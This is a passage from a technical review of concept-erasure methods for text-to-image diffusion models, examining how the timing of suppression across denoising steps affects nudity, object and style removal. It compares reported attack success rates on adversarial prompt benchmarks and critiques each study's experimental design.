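A more basic problem arises when TASN reselects its channels at each step. The calculation counts as damage only changes to the part of the signal outside the active channels. TASN leaves that part alone, so the calculated damage is zero at any suppression strength, and the theorem gives no reason to use less than complete suppression at any step. Weaker suppression can still help because the active channels also carry other content, but the theorem doesn't count damage to that content.

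### Why does weaker suppression erase more?

On P4D, TASN had an attack success rate of 10.93%, compared with 18.54% for SN, and a CLIP score of 31.37, compared with 30.64. The theorem predicts the better CLIP score but not the better erasure, because its calculation holds the amount of removal fixed and covers only how to reduce the damage. At every step, TASN suppresses a subset of SN's channels, at the same strength or less.

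The team's main evidence that timing explains the gain is a comparison at equal budget. They define budget as the number of suppressed channels times the strength of suppression, summed over the run. SN deletes 1,638 channels at each of 30 steps, for a budget of 49,140, while TASN uses 19,068. The researchers therefore reduced the share of channels SN selects from 20% to 8%, which gave it a budget of 19,650. Its success rate rose to 43.27%, and its CLIP score was 31.16.

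So TASN makes much better use of a small amount of suppression than SN does. But the comparison changes two things, because the reduced version of SN spreads its suppression over the whole run and also never touches the remaining 12% of the channels. A cleaner test would keep the 20% selection and either lower the strength to 39% at every step or apply TASN's strengths in a shuffled order.

Testing the two parts of TASN separately gives more information:

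| Version | ASR on P4D | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| SN, 20% of channels | 18.54% | 30.64 |
| Adaptive strength only | 12.76% | 31.25 |
| Adaptive choice of channels only | 11.71% | 31.19 |
| Both (TASN) | 10.93% | 31.37 |
| Both, $\gamma=0.5$ | 9.88% | 31.07 |
| Both, $\gamma=2$ | 11.14% | 31.42 |

Choosing channels at each step gives nearly all of the improvement in erasure, even without the energy-based strengths that weaken late steps. But the choice of channels also depends on the step, so it is itself a form of timing.

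The version with adaptive strength alone is the hardest to explain. It suppresses the same channels as SN, but less strongly. Based on the energy shares, its average strength is at most 53% in the second window, 26% in the third and 14% in the last. If each window's reduction shrinks in proportion and the first keeps its full effect, the total reduction should be about 40 points and the success rate about 29%, but the measured rate was 12.76%. Either weak suppression is nearly as effective as full suppression in the later windows, or full suppression somehow brings nudity back.

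Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because TASN also beat SN on the six other sets of scores the team reports. One possibility is that deleting the channels outright removes information about clothing along with nudity, since those channels can produce whole figures. Another is that heavy suppression distorts the image in ways that NudeNet misclassifies as bare skin. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and testing them would require looking at the images on which SN fails and TASN succeeds.

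### Comparison with other erasers

The table below gives attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each column is a set of test prompts, and Ring-A-Bell has three versions. CA maps a concept to an anchor, MACE combines closed-form editing with fine-tuning, and SAFREE shifts the prompt's text vectors away from unsafe directions. ANT and SDErasure, described in later sections, are fine-tuning methods that treat some denoising steps differently from others.

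| Eraser | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA | I2P | Ring-A-Bell K16 | K38 | K77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.76 | 50.70 | 68.10 | 25.03 | 97.89 | 94.74 | 87.37 |
| *Fine-tuning* | | | | | | | |
| ESD | 50.24 | 26.06 | 24.80 | 13.04 | 76.84 | 78.95 | 74.74 |
| CA | 63.41 | 44.37 | 58.50 | 19.30 | 88.42 | 88.42 | 84.21 |
| MACE | 68.29 | 50.70 | 66.00 | 25.56 | 89.47 | 95.79 | 93.68 |
| SDID | 66.83 | 48.59 | 62.00 | 23.12 | 95.79 | 91.58 | 84.21 |
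| ANT | 32.46 | 15.98 | 13.44 | 14.37 | 62.66 | 70.17 | 61.35 |
| SDErasure | 17.68 | 13.88 | 16.77 | 7.52 | 66.24 | 68.01 | 77.30 |
| *Closed-form editing* | | | | | | | |
| UCE | 38.05 | 21.13 | 41.00 | 8.06 | 22.11 | 18.95 | 21.05 |
| RECE | 21.46 | 9.15 | 25.00 | 4.24 | 10.53 | 9.47 | 7.37 |
| *During sampling* | | | | | | | |
| SLD, medium | 43.90 | 23.94 | 48.70 | 8.38 | 68.42 | 60.00 | 50.53 |
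| SLD, strong | 11.71 | 7.04 | 7.70 | 2.33 | 18.95 | 10.53 | 6.32 |
| SAFREE | 38.54 | 14.79 | 29.90 | 6.26 | 65.26 | 55.79 | 45.26 |
| SN | 18.54 | 8.45 | 17.60 | 4.24 | 41.05 | 35.79 | 30.53 |
| TASN | 10.93 | 6.94 | 12.23 | 2.29 | 30.21 | 10.14 | 20.96 |

TASN has the lowest rate on I2P, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, but it leads the strong setting of SLD by only 0.04, 0.78 and 0.10 points, respectively. The gap on P4D is one or two prompts. RECE beats TASN on all three versions of Ring-A-Bell, by almost 20 points on K16, and strong SLD beats it on K16, K77 and MMA. TASN does less damage to harmless images than RECE or strong SLD at a similar level of erasure.

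The same pattern appears in a broader test of all 36 concepts with 20 prompts each, where a CLIP-based classifier judged the images:

| Group | SN | SLD, strong | TASN | TASN's CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 38.5% | 28.3% | 25.6% | 31.42 |
| Objects | 45.2% | 33.4% | 36.7% | 31.35 |
| Styles | 54.8% | 44.1% | 41.2% | 31.28 |

Strong SLD erased objects better than TASN did, though its CLIP scores were lower, between 30.58 and 30.74. Under all three erasure methods, the classifier still detected styles most often. Styles may be harder to erase, or the classifier may detect them more readily; the comparison can't separate these explanations because it lacks success rates for the unedited model.

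The nudity table's ranking of methods is less reliable than its two decimal places imply. All its rows except those for ANT, SDErasure and TASN match the ones Bae and colleagues published. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate comparison on the same model. Its P4D scores for SAFREE (38.40%) and ESD (53.40%) are similar to the table's, but it gives MACE 20.65% instead of 68.29% and RECE 49.47% instead of 21.46%, which reverses their order. MACE does about as badly in the table as no eraser at all, so the tested copy may not have been set up properly to erase nudity. With differences this large between comparisons, a lead of less than a point is weak evidence that one eraser is better than another.

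### A strong push late in the run doesn't show that the image is still open

The paper concludes from its energy curves that content is settled early and that removing a style requires "continuous enforcement". But energy measures how much the prompt pushes the image at a given step, and that push may continue after the image has settled. In a run for a Picasso portrait, the word "Picasso" keeps adding to the image features until the end, whether or not the portrait would look any different without it. PCI found that a style usually has to enter the prompt early to appear at all, but the prompt could still keep pushing towards that style long afterwards.

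The energy profile also comes from ordinary runs, in which nothing suppresses the concept. After early suppression, the partial image lacks the concept, and the prompt may then steer the image toward the concept more strongly in the middle of the run than the profile indicates. TASN can't adjust for this because it fixes its schedule before generation begins.

Showing whether styles need suppression throughout the run would take a window experiment on styles, but the team tested only nudity. Results from other erasers are mixed. *GRACE* (2026) reports the best timestep for its intervention, on a scale where larger values are earlier in the run, as 0.2 for Van Gogh, 0.5 for the cartoon dog Snoopy, 0.6 for nudity and 0.7 for a celebrity, Ariana. This matches TASN's order, in which unsafe content comes before style. But each value is a compromise between erasing the target and protecting other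 concepts. Intervening earlier erased more but did more harm to neighbouring concepts, so Van Gogh's late value may reflect the need to protect other painters' styles.

Zhou and colleagues found that erasing a concept only in a short early window can be enough on FLUX. Their eraser removes the part of the text's value vectors that points towards the target. It removed Snoopy when it acted in steps 1 to 6 of 30, whether or not it continued afterwards. It didn't work reliably when it started after step 6. In TASN's test, by contrast, five steps of SN on Stable Diffusion 1.4 left more than half of the nudity in place. The difference may come from the model, the strength of the eraser or the prompts, which were adversarial only in the nudity test. Also, the evidence for Snoopy consists of example images, with no success rates.

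Zhou and colleagues then adopted steps 1 to 6 as their standard window. On FLUX, their eraser lowered the CLIP match to "Van Gogh" from 24.51 to 21.64, the best result among the eight erasers they compared. If their style tests also used the standard window, the eraser achieved this despite stopping after a fifth of the run. Pencil sketches were harder to erase, and some grey strokes and sketch-like textures remained until the researchers increased the eraser's strength. They didn't change the window, so it's unclear whether a few more steps of suppression would also have removed the strokes.

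## Safety guidance and negative prompts that start late

With its usual settings, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) does nothing for the first 7 to 15 steps of a 50-step run. The delay is meant to keep the picture's composition intact, and research on negative prompts also favours a delay. But in the window test on nudity, suppression was most effective at the very start, and several newer safety methods act strongly at the start and then stop.

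### A safety term with a warm-up

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, had the network make three noise predictions at every step: one without a prompt, one with the user's prompt $c$, and one with a list $S$ of unsafe things, such as hate, violence and nudity. They combined the three as

$$\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(z_t)+\alpha\big[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t)-\gamma\big],\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,S)-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t)\big].$$

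The term $\gamma$ pushes the image away from the unsafe list. The factor $\mu$ has a separate value for each element of the latent and depends on the difference $d=\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,S)$. Where $d$ is below a threshold $\lambda$, $\mu$ equals $s\,|d|$, capped at 1. Elsewhere it is 0. Raising $\lambda$ makes the guidance act on more of the latent, and raising the scale $s$ brings it to full strength at smaller differences.

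During the warm-up, the sampler calculates $\gamma$ but doesn't apply it. It keeps a running average of the results and adds a share $s_m$ of that average to $\gamma$ at every step. This momentum helps remove large unsafe areas that formed during the warm-up. If the unsafe direction stayed constant, the first $\gamma$ applied under the strong setting would be about 1.7 times as large as without momentum.

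The four recommended settings differ in much more than the length of the warm-up:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale $s$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum $s_m$ | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SLD | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.28 |
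| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.76 |

The percentages come from ten images for each of the 4,703 prompts in I2P, the team's collection of real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The classifiers' false-alarm rate was also about 9%, so the maximum setting may have removed nearly all the inappropriate content. But it's unclear from the table how much of the improvement comes from starting earlier, because strength, threshold and momentum also increase. Measuring that would require changing only the warm-up.

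Some comparisons suggest that strong guidance can compensate for starting late. An ordinary negative prompt, active from the first step, left 18% of images inappropriate, about the same as the medium setting, which starts ten steps late. The strong setting's standard warm-up covers most of the window in which early suppression worked best, yet it still beat Spectral Nullification on adversarial nudity prompts in the earlier comparison.

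Schramowski and colleagues warn that strong safety guidance at the start can change the whole picture before its main parts form. They recommend a warm-up of 5 to 20 steps before guidance begins, and never more than half the run. The weak setting could remove splatters of blood but not severe injuries. On nude images, the medium setting tended to add a bikini, and the strong and maximum settings added progressively more clothing.

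### What a negative prompt does before the object exists

A negative prompt for glasses has nothing to act on until the main prompt has produced a face. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the cross-attention to individual words through 30-step runs of Stable Diffusion 2. When "glasses" was in the main prompt, attention to the word settled on the head of the woman in the image within the first four steps. When it was in the negative prompt, attention didn't settle there until the eighth step. The delay arises because the network makes a separate prediction for each prompt from the same noisy image, and the predictions affect each other only through the image that results from subtracting one from the other.

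The team measured the delay by dividing the strength of attention to the negative word by that to the most closely related word in the main prompt, such as "woman" for "glasses". They averaged this ratio over ten pairs of prompts and ten seeds. For nouns, the ratio peaked at about step 5, which they call the critical step, and then fell as the object disappeared. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off around step 10, because the object has to appear before an adjective can apply to it.

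Ban and colleagues propose that a negative prompt removes an object by cancellation. In their account, the model predicts the same object in the same place for both the negative prompt and the main prompt, and the subtraction removes it. In one successful run, attention to "potted plant" reached the right spot between steps 4 and 7. In a failed run, it arrived at step 8, when the plant was nearly complete, and only fine details changed.

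Using a negative prompt only at the start can even create the object it names. In one example, the original picture had no glasses, but a negative prompt for glasses during the first three steps produced a pair. The researchers call this reverse activation. Their explanation is that subtracting an object from an empty background leaves a mark with the object's outline, which the network develops into the object once the negative prompt stops. A negative prompt that stays on prevents this by continuing to cancel the object.

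The team tested the explanation on five pairs of prompts. As expected, the main prompt's predicted noise moved further towards the unwanted object when the negative prompt was active. The evidence that this tendency then persists is weaker. Noise predictions at neighbouring steps had a similarity of up to 99.5%, but they would be similar whatever the picture showed, because they describe almost the same noise in almost the same image.

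To find the best time to intervene, the researchers varied the step at which the negative prompt started and counted how many consecutive steps it needed to remove the object. In one case, a negative prompt that started at the first step needed about ten steps, while one that started at the sixth needed only about four. Both had to run until around step 10, so the first five steps contributed almost nothing to the removal. Negative prompts that started after step 11 failed to remove the object.

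They then used steps 5 to 15 as the standard window in a larger test, with 1,000 captions from each of six collections and five seeds per caption. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, listed the objects in each picture, and the team tried to generate the picture again without one of them:

| Judge | Removed, all steps | Removed, steps 5–15 | Short window closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
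| GPT-4V | 63% | 54% | 83% |
| People | 80% | 65% | 88% |

The paper's caption swaps the two removal columns, but the reported ratios and text fit only the reading used here. The short window preserved the picture better but reduced successful removals by between a seventh and a fifth, which is more than the "minimal impact" the paper claims. The window starts later and ends earlier than the full run, so the test can't show which change caused the reduction.

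These results may be compatible with the finding that early suppression removes the most nudity. Spectral Nullification deletes the channels that carry the concept rather than subtracting a predicted object, so it has no obvious way of creating an outline by mistake. The prompts in the nudity test also pushed towards the concept from the first step, whereas reverse activation appeared with objects that the original picture didn't contain.

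### Guidance only in the middle of the run

Even ordinary guidance towards the user's prompt can do harm at the start. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, kept the usual guidance weight only between two noise levels and set it to 1 elsewhere:

$$w(\sigma)=\begin{cases}w & \sigma_{\text{lo}}<\sigma\le\sigma_{\text{hi}}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

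At a weight of 1, the prompt still shapes the image, but the sampler doesn't amplify its effect. On EDM2-XXL, a large model that generates ImageNet classes, limiting extra guidance to 6 of the 32 steps, at noise levels between 0.19 and 1.61, improved FID from 1.81 to 1.40. A small version of the model improved from 2.23 to 1.68, and a diffusion transformer from 3.04 to 2.40. The best interval depended on the measure. With a newer score based on a different image-recognition network, it was between noise levels of 0.60 and 5.00.

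At high noise, guidance pulled the images for each prompt towards a few standard compositions and oversaturated their colours. At low noise it made little difference, so leaving it out mainly saved time. The team also tried switching guidance on or off at single steps. These tests always underestimated the harm, which seems to build up over consecutive steps. Measuring an eraser at single steps could mislead in the same way.

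For SDXL, the researchers chose an interval of 0.28 to 5.42 by eye. With their sampler, the first 10 and last 6 of 32 steps get no extra guidance. In a run of 50 evenly spaced steps, guidance would begin near step 9, about when SLD's strong and medium settings start to take effect.

This agreement supports a late start only when the aim is to preserve variety and composition. Early guidance scores badly because it strongly affects what the picture contains, but that effect is useful for removing a concept. At the low-noise end, guidance does little good or harm, so skipping it makes sense for either aim.

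Limiting guidance also has a side effect on safety, because at a weight of 1 a negative prompt cancels out of the guidance formula:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{neg}}+1\cdot\big[\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\varepsilon_{\text{neg}}\big]=\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} .$$

With the interval above, a negative prompt against nudity on SDXL would therefore have no effect during the first 10 steps.

### Starting strong and stopping early

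The eraser Safe Denoiser acts only between $t=1{,}000$ and $t=780$, roughly the first 11 of 50 steps. It stops about where SLD's medium setting starts. *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) makes a theoretical case for acting only in the early steps. Its method, SGF, pushes the partial image away from a set of unsafe example images, and the nearest examples have the most influence.

Let $h$ be the image's safety margin, negative in the unsafe region, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the push. Time $u$ runs forward from pure noise, and $u_c$ is the deadline for making the image safe. Kim and colleagues assume that near the boundary of the unsafe region the push raises $h$ at a rate of at least $\mu\beta$, and that the model's own movement changes $h$ at a rate of at most $L\,|h|$. In the worst case the model carries an unsafe image deeper into the unsafe region, so that

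$$\frac{dh}{du}\ge L\,h+\mu\beta .$$

If $L$ is constant, a push at time $u$ adds $\mu\beta\,e^{L(u_c-u)}$ to the margin at the deadline. With $L=5$ and a deadline a fifth of the way through the run, a push at the start adds $e\approx2.7$ times as much to that margin as the same push at the deadline. The same amount of guidance is therefore more effective when applied earlier.

The conclusion depends on which side of the boundary the image is on. The assumption limits how fast the model moves the image, but not in which direction. If the image is already safe and the prompt keeps pulling it back toward the boundary, the worst-case bound is $dh/du\ge -L\,h+\mu\beta$. The effect of an early push then fades, so a later push has more effect.

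Kim and colleagues also assume that an image that is safe at the deadline stays safe without further guidance. When Spectral Nullification stopped after five of 30 steps, nudity appeared about twice as often as when it continued. Either the images weren't yet safe when it stopped, or the prompt brought the nudity back.

In a two-dimensional toy example, the generated points matched the intended distribution more closely when guidance stopped early (a squared distance of 0.937) than when it continued throughout (1.009). *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports a similar pattern in generators that build an image at successively larger scales instead of removing noise, where guidance was unnecessary for the later half of the scales.

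### Looking at the picture before acting

A fixed schedule changes harmless pictures along with unsafe ones. *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a vision-language model to check the provisional clean image for each unwanted concept. It checks twice, at $0.8T$ and $0.4T$ on a scale that counts down from $T$, which is after 10 and 30 steps of a 50-step run. If it finds none of the concepts, generation continues unchanged.

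After 10 steps, the provisional image shows structure, such as a body or a bird. Finer features appear later and, in the paper's example, make Van Gogh's style easier to recognise. The rate of correct detections rises until about the middle of the run, then stays close to 100%.

If the check finds a concept, the method replaces part of the cross-attention for the rest of the run:

$$(1-M)\cdot\mathrm{Attn}(z_t,c)+M\cdot\mathrm{Attn}(z_t,c^*) .$$

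Here $c^*$ is a substitute description, such as "covered from neck to toe in clothing" for nudity. After the early check, the mask $M$ covers only the locations that match the concept, but after the late check it covers the whole image, because little time remains and a style has no single location.

Meng and colleagues tested six concepts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 100 prompts each and two images per prompt. The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector still found the concept:

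| Concept | No eraser | SLD, maximum | SAFREE | Concept Corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 61.5 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| Shocking content | 95.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 37.0 |
| Bird | 89.5 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 |
| Couch | 92.5 | 67.0 | 58.5 | 4.5 |
| Van Gogh's style | 99.5 | 9.0 | 30.5 | 2.0 |
| Monet's style | 99.0 | 45.5 | 31.0 | 3.5 |

All three erasers had to suppress the six concepts at once, which may put SLD at a disadvantage because it combines them in a single unsafe direction. Concept Corrector also did less damage to harmless images than SLD, with a CLIP score of 30.81 compared with 28.91 for SLD and 31.73 for the unedited model. On adversarial prompts, nudity remained in 5% of images and birds in 1%.

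The team also ran the method with only one check, which tests how late an eraser can start:

| Steps before the check | Images with nudity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% |
| 10 | 12.0% |
| 20 | 22.0% |
| 30 | 40.0% |
| 40 | 53.5% |

These figures use the whole-image correction. The check at step 0 fails because the image has no recognizable content yet. Detection improves from step 10 onward, so the failure rate must rise because the correction has fewer steps left to work. A correction that began after 30 steps still removed about a third of the nudity. This is much more than Spectral Nullification achieved in the last third of its run, but too little for a safety system.

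Using both checks lowered nudity to 4.0%. For Van Gogh's style, limiting the late correction to the matching locations raised the failure rate from 2.0% to 11.0%. Changes in the last 20 steps therefore still affected whether the detector recognised the style.

Ordinary negative guidance reduced the share of images containing nudity from 61.5% to 18.5% when applied from the start of the run, but only to 48.5% when applied after a check detected nudity. Missed detections can't explain most of this gap, because the attention-based correction removed nearly four fifths of the nudity with only the early check.

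This result seems to conflict with the object-removal tests, since step 10 of 50 corresponds to step 6 of 30, close to the best starting point Ban and colleagues found. The prompts may explain the difference. Meng and colleagues chose the prompts that produced the most nudity, so each one kept steering the image towards nudity after the negative guidance began. Many of the objects in the other test may have been incidental details that the caption didn't ask for. A starting step that works for removing objects therefore may not work for negative prompts used for safety.

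The checks also increase the time to generate an image from 2.8 to 8.5 seconds, mostly because of the vision-language model. Simpler detectors reduced this to 4.3 seconds with similar erasure, but the same detectors also scored the finished images, so the erasure result may be too favourable.

*Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) uses the provisional image at every step to estimate how strongly the concept is present, and applies no negative guidance while the estimate is below a threshold. The threshold for nudity is 30 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 75 on SDXL, so it needs adjusting for each model.

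A method that waits until a concept is visible cannot act during the first steps. Gong (2026), in *Dynamic Eraser for Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, instead looks for the concept in the first cross-attention layer of the U-Net's middle block. The method compares the layer's average output with typical outputs for sensitive and harmless prompts, and corrects the features only when the average is clearly closer to the sensitive ones. Gong reports that this layer separates sensitive from harmless prompts even at early steps, which fits the earlier finding that the middle block carries layout information before anything is visible. The method erased 85.1% of unsafe content, 97.3% of objects and 99.4% of painting styles.

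*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adjusts existing safety guidance at each step. It first rejects any possible correction that conflicts too much with the harmless part of the prompt or applies to too little of the image or prompt. From the rest it picks the one that opposes the unsafe content most directly. If it rejects them all, it adds nothing to the underlying eraser. Its results on adversarial nudity prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 allow a comparison with SGF when each is added to SLD:

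| Method | Ring-A-Bell ASR | UnlearnDiffAtk ASR | MMA ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eraser | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 |
| SLD + SGF | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.83 |
| SLD + Decoupled Safety Control | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.68 |

Adjusting the guidance to the partial image gave the lowest rates, but the methods differ in the direction of the guidance as well as its timing. Low rates can also be misleading. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that safety classifiers often label an image as safe when generation has collapsed into meaningless noise. The FID scores can't rule this out, because they were computed on images generated from harmless COCO captions, where guidance that responds to unsafe content should rarely act.

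## Retraining the later steps while leaving the early ones intact

*Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds a delay like SLD's warm-up into the model's weights, so that users can't simply switch the erasure off. Its fine-tuning method, ANT, trains the model to begin an image of the unwanted concept as usual and steer away from it some steps later. Another method, TRCE, retrains the early steps instead. Both papers report strong erasure of nudity.

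ANT is a response to two kinds of failure. When Li and colleagues erased "cat" with ESD, which pushes away from the concept at every step, many images had visible artefacts. MACE, with "forest" as the anchor concept, did reasonably well in simple scenes but produced incoherent images in busier ones. The researchers argue that the early steps turn noise into a plausible layout, and that pushing away from a concept during those steps can leave the image unlike any natural one.

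### Reversing the guidance partway through

They first tried the idea without any training, by changing the sign of classifier-free guidance during a run:

$$\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+s\cdot\mathrm{sgn}(t-t')\,\delta(c).$$

In this formula, $s$ is the guidance strength, $\delta(c)$ is the guidance direction, and $t$ counts down from 50 to 1. The sign is $+1$ while $t$ is above $t'$ and $-1$ from $t'$ onward, so guidance first moves the image toward the prompt and then away from it.

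Reversing the guidance after 5 steps ($t'=45$) destroyed the structure of the image. After 15 steps ($t'=35$), a doctor became a model, a man became a woman, and old and young people became middle-aged, while the images still looked natural. After 25 steps ($t'=25$), only fine details changed. The evidence is a few example images with no success rates, but it fits the two-class calculation. A doctor and a model share most of their coarse outline, so one can still replace the other fairly late in sampling.

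The windows that the team then used for training open much earlier than the demonstration would suggest:

| Target | $t'$ | Steps before erasure begins | Share of run in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' styles | 47 | 3 | 94% |
| Nudity | 43 | 7 | 86% |
| Celebrities | 40 | 10 | 80% |

This reading assumes that the training settings also count steps from 50 to 1. If they used the 1,000-point scale, the windows would cover only the last two or three steps, probably too few to erase anything. Under this assumption, the paper's "mid-to-late" stage is most of the run, and the window for styles opens before the reversal that destroyed the structure. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps training reproduces the reversal only in part, which would make an early start less harmful and more necessary.

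### Four terms in the loss

ANT's loss has one term that erases and three that protect:

$$L=L_{\text{preserve}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{erase}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{early}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{late}} .$$

With $\theta^*$ for the frozen original weights, $\delta^*$ for the original model's guidance direction and $\eta$ for strength, the terms are

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{preserve}}&=\mathbb E_{t>t'}\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-[\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)+\eta\,\delta^*(c)]\big\|^2\\
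L_{\text{erase}}&=\mathbb E_{t<t'}\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-[\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\,\delta^*(c)]\big\|^2\\
L_{\text{early}}&=\mathbb E_{t>t'}\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\big\|^2\\
L_{\text{late}}&=\mathbb E_{t<t'}\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\big\|^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The erasing term is ESD's loss, restricted to the later steps. The preserving term protects the layout by keeping the early prompted predictions pointed towards the concept; with $\eta=1$, its target is the original model's prediction. The last two terms keep the unprompted prediction unchanged before and after $t'$. That prediction enters the guidance formula for every prompt, so changing it would also change pictures of unrelated things.

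If training met all four targets perfectly, ordinary guidance with the new weights would give $\varepsilon_{\theta^*}+s\eta\,\delta^*$ in the early steps and $\varepsilon_{\theta^*}-s\eta\,\delta^*$ in the later ones. With $\eta=1$, this is the same as the reversed formula, but it doesn't need a special sampler.

ANT spends half of its training holding the early steps in place, because each update draws one timestep from each side of $t'$. For nudity, the 7 protected steps get as many draws as the 43 steps in the window, or about six times as many per step. For styles, the per-step ratio is about sixteen to one.

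### Results for nudity, celebrities and styles

On the 4,703 I2P prompts, ANT reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected from 743 to 23, compared with 123 for ESD-u and 111 for MACE. Its CLIP score on harmless captions was 30.64, down from 31.34 for the unedited model.

Little of this result can be credited to timing, because ANT also chooses which weights to train. Li and colleagues computed how strongly the loss depends on each weight for many combinations of prompt and seed, and selected only the weights that passed a threshold every time. Training the whole U-Net with the same loss left 295 body parts, more than twice as many as ESD-u. Choosing the weights from a single prompt and seed left 323. ANT's lead over ESD on nudity thus depends on the choice of weights, and nobody trained those weights with ESD's loss to see whether the later window adds anything. Li and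 colleagues also left adversarial prompts for future work, and *Not All Steps Matter* found that ANT still produced nudity for about a third of the P4D prompts.

The test on 100 celebrities is more informative about the loss. ANT trains a small add-on for each person, known as a LoRA, and merges all 100 into the model with MACE's closed-form procedure. A face-recognition program then looked for the erased people and for 100 others whom the model was supposed to keep:

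| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | Images with a clear face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% | 98.8% |
| ESD-u | 4.1% | 39.1% | 47.2% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 37.9% | 71.8% |
| MACE | 4.3% | 84.6% | 98.2% |
| ANT | 4.3% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

ESD-u produced a clear face in fewer than half of the images, which supports the complaint that pushing away from a concept starting at the first step ruins pictures. But MACE kept the faces as well as ANT did, without waiting for the later steps, by steering towards an anchor. ANT's advantage over MACE is 3.5 percentage points in keeping the celebrities who were not being erased.

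For 100 artists' styles, ANT's gain is smaller, and it harms other outputs more than MACE does. ANT lowered the CLIP match to the erased artists from 29.63 to 20.60, compared with 22.59 for MACE. But it also lowered the match to the artists it was meant to keep from 28.90 to 26.78, compared with 28.58 for MACE. The paper's overall score is the difference between the two matches, which puts ANT ahead by 6.18 to 5.99. On harmless captions, MACE scored 29.51 while ANT fell to 27.63, a large drop given how little CLIP scores usually move.

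### One set of weights for every step

The simplest version of the idea would be to apply ESD's loss to the later steps only and add nothing else. Li and colleagues tried this on the 100 celebrities, along with several other combinations. The last column is the harmonic mean of the success rates at erasing and keeping:

| Terms in the loss | Erased recognised | Others recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
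| Erasing at every step | 1.9% | 77.9% | 0.868 |
| Erasing at every step, unprompted prediction protected | 0.4% | 78.5% | 0.878 |
| Erasing at later steps only | 3.1% | 80.9% | 0.882 |
| Later steps only, late unprompted prediction protected | 0.8% | 80.1% | 0.887 |
| Later steps only, early prompted prediction protected | 9.1% | 85.5% | 0.881 |
| All four terms | 4.3% | 88.1% | 0.917 |

Confining the erasing term to the later steps improved the preservation of other celebrities by only 3 points. The researchers conclude that the training still disturbed the early predictions, and suggest that this happens because the model uses the same weights at every timestep.

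The table supports them indirectly. If late training had left the early predictions unchanged, a term that holds those predictions in place would have had almost nothing to correct (at $\eta=1$, nothing at all). But adding the term raised recognition of the other celebrities from 80.9% to 85.5% and tripled recognition of the erased ones. Either protecting the early steps weakened the erasure in the later ones, or the "late" eraser had been partly erasing in the early steps, on which it was never trained. The paper doesn't report a comparison of the early predictions before and after training, which would show directly whether they changed.

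Other research had already found the same conflict in ordinary training. Suppose training on timestep $r$ moves the weights a small distance $\kappa$ against the gradient of the loss $L_r$. The loss at another timestep $t$ then changes by about

$$-\kappa\,\big\langle\nabla L_r,\nabla L_t\big\rangle ,$$

which is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular. Hang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Diffusion Training via Min-SNR Weighting Strategy*, fine-tuned a model on timesteps 100–200, 200–300 or 300–400 alone and measured its error everywhere else. Neighbouring timesteps tended to improve, while distant ones often got worse. *Addressing Negative Transfer in Diffusion Models* (2023) likewise reports that gradients agree less as the gap between two noise levels widens. Both studied the normal denoising loss, so they show that weights carry changes between timesteps but not how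 far an erasure spreads.

For ANT, the conflict between the two training targets should be greatest at $t'$. The network receives almost the same noisy image and timestep on either side of $t'$, but the targets differ by $2\eta\,\delta^*$. Learning to repel the concept just after $t'$ will therefore tend to affect the steps just before it, and with only 3 to 10 protected steps, none of them is far from $t'$.

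Early and late steps are even harder to treat separately in the celebrity experiment, because the merging procedure, like UCE, makes the same change to the keys and values at every step. Only the image features that attend to them differ between steps. The preserving term can therefore only favour changes that happen to have little effect on the early steps.

*GRACE* trains its adapter only on timesteps between 400 and 800, roughly steps 10 to 30 of 50, on the grounds that noisier images carry too little meaning and cleaner ones leave too little room for change. But the same weights are used at every step, so this training range doesn't by itself limit where the adapter acts. Keeping adapters separate and switching them on after step 10 would leave the early steps intact, but a user could then leave them off.

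### Erasing in the early steps instead

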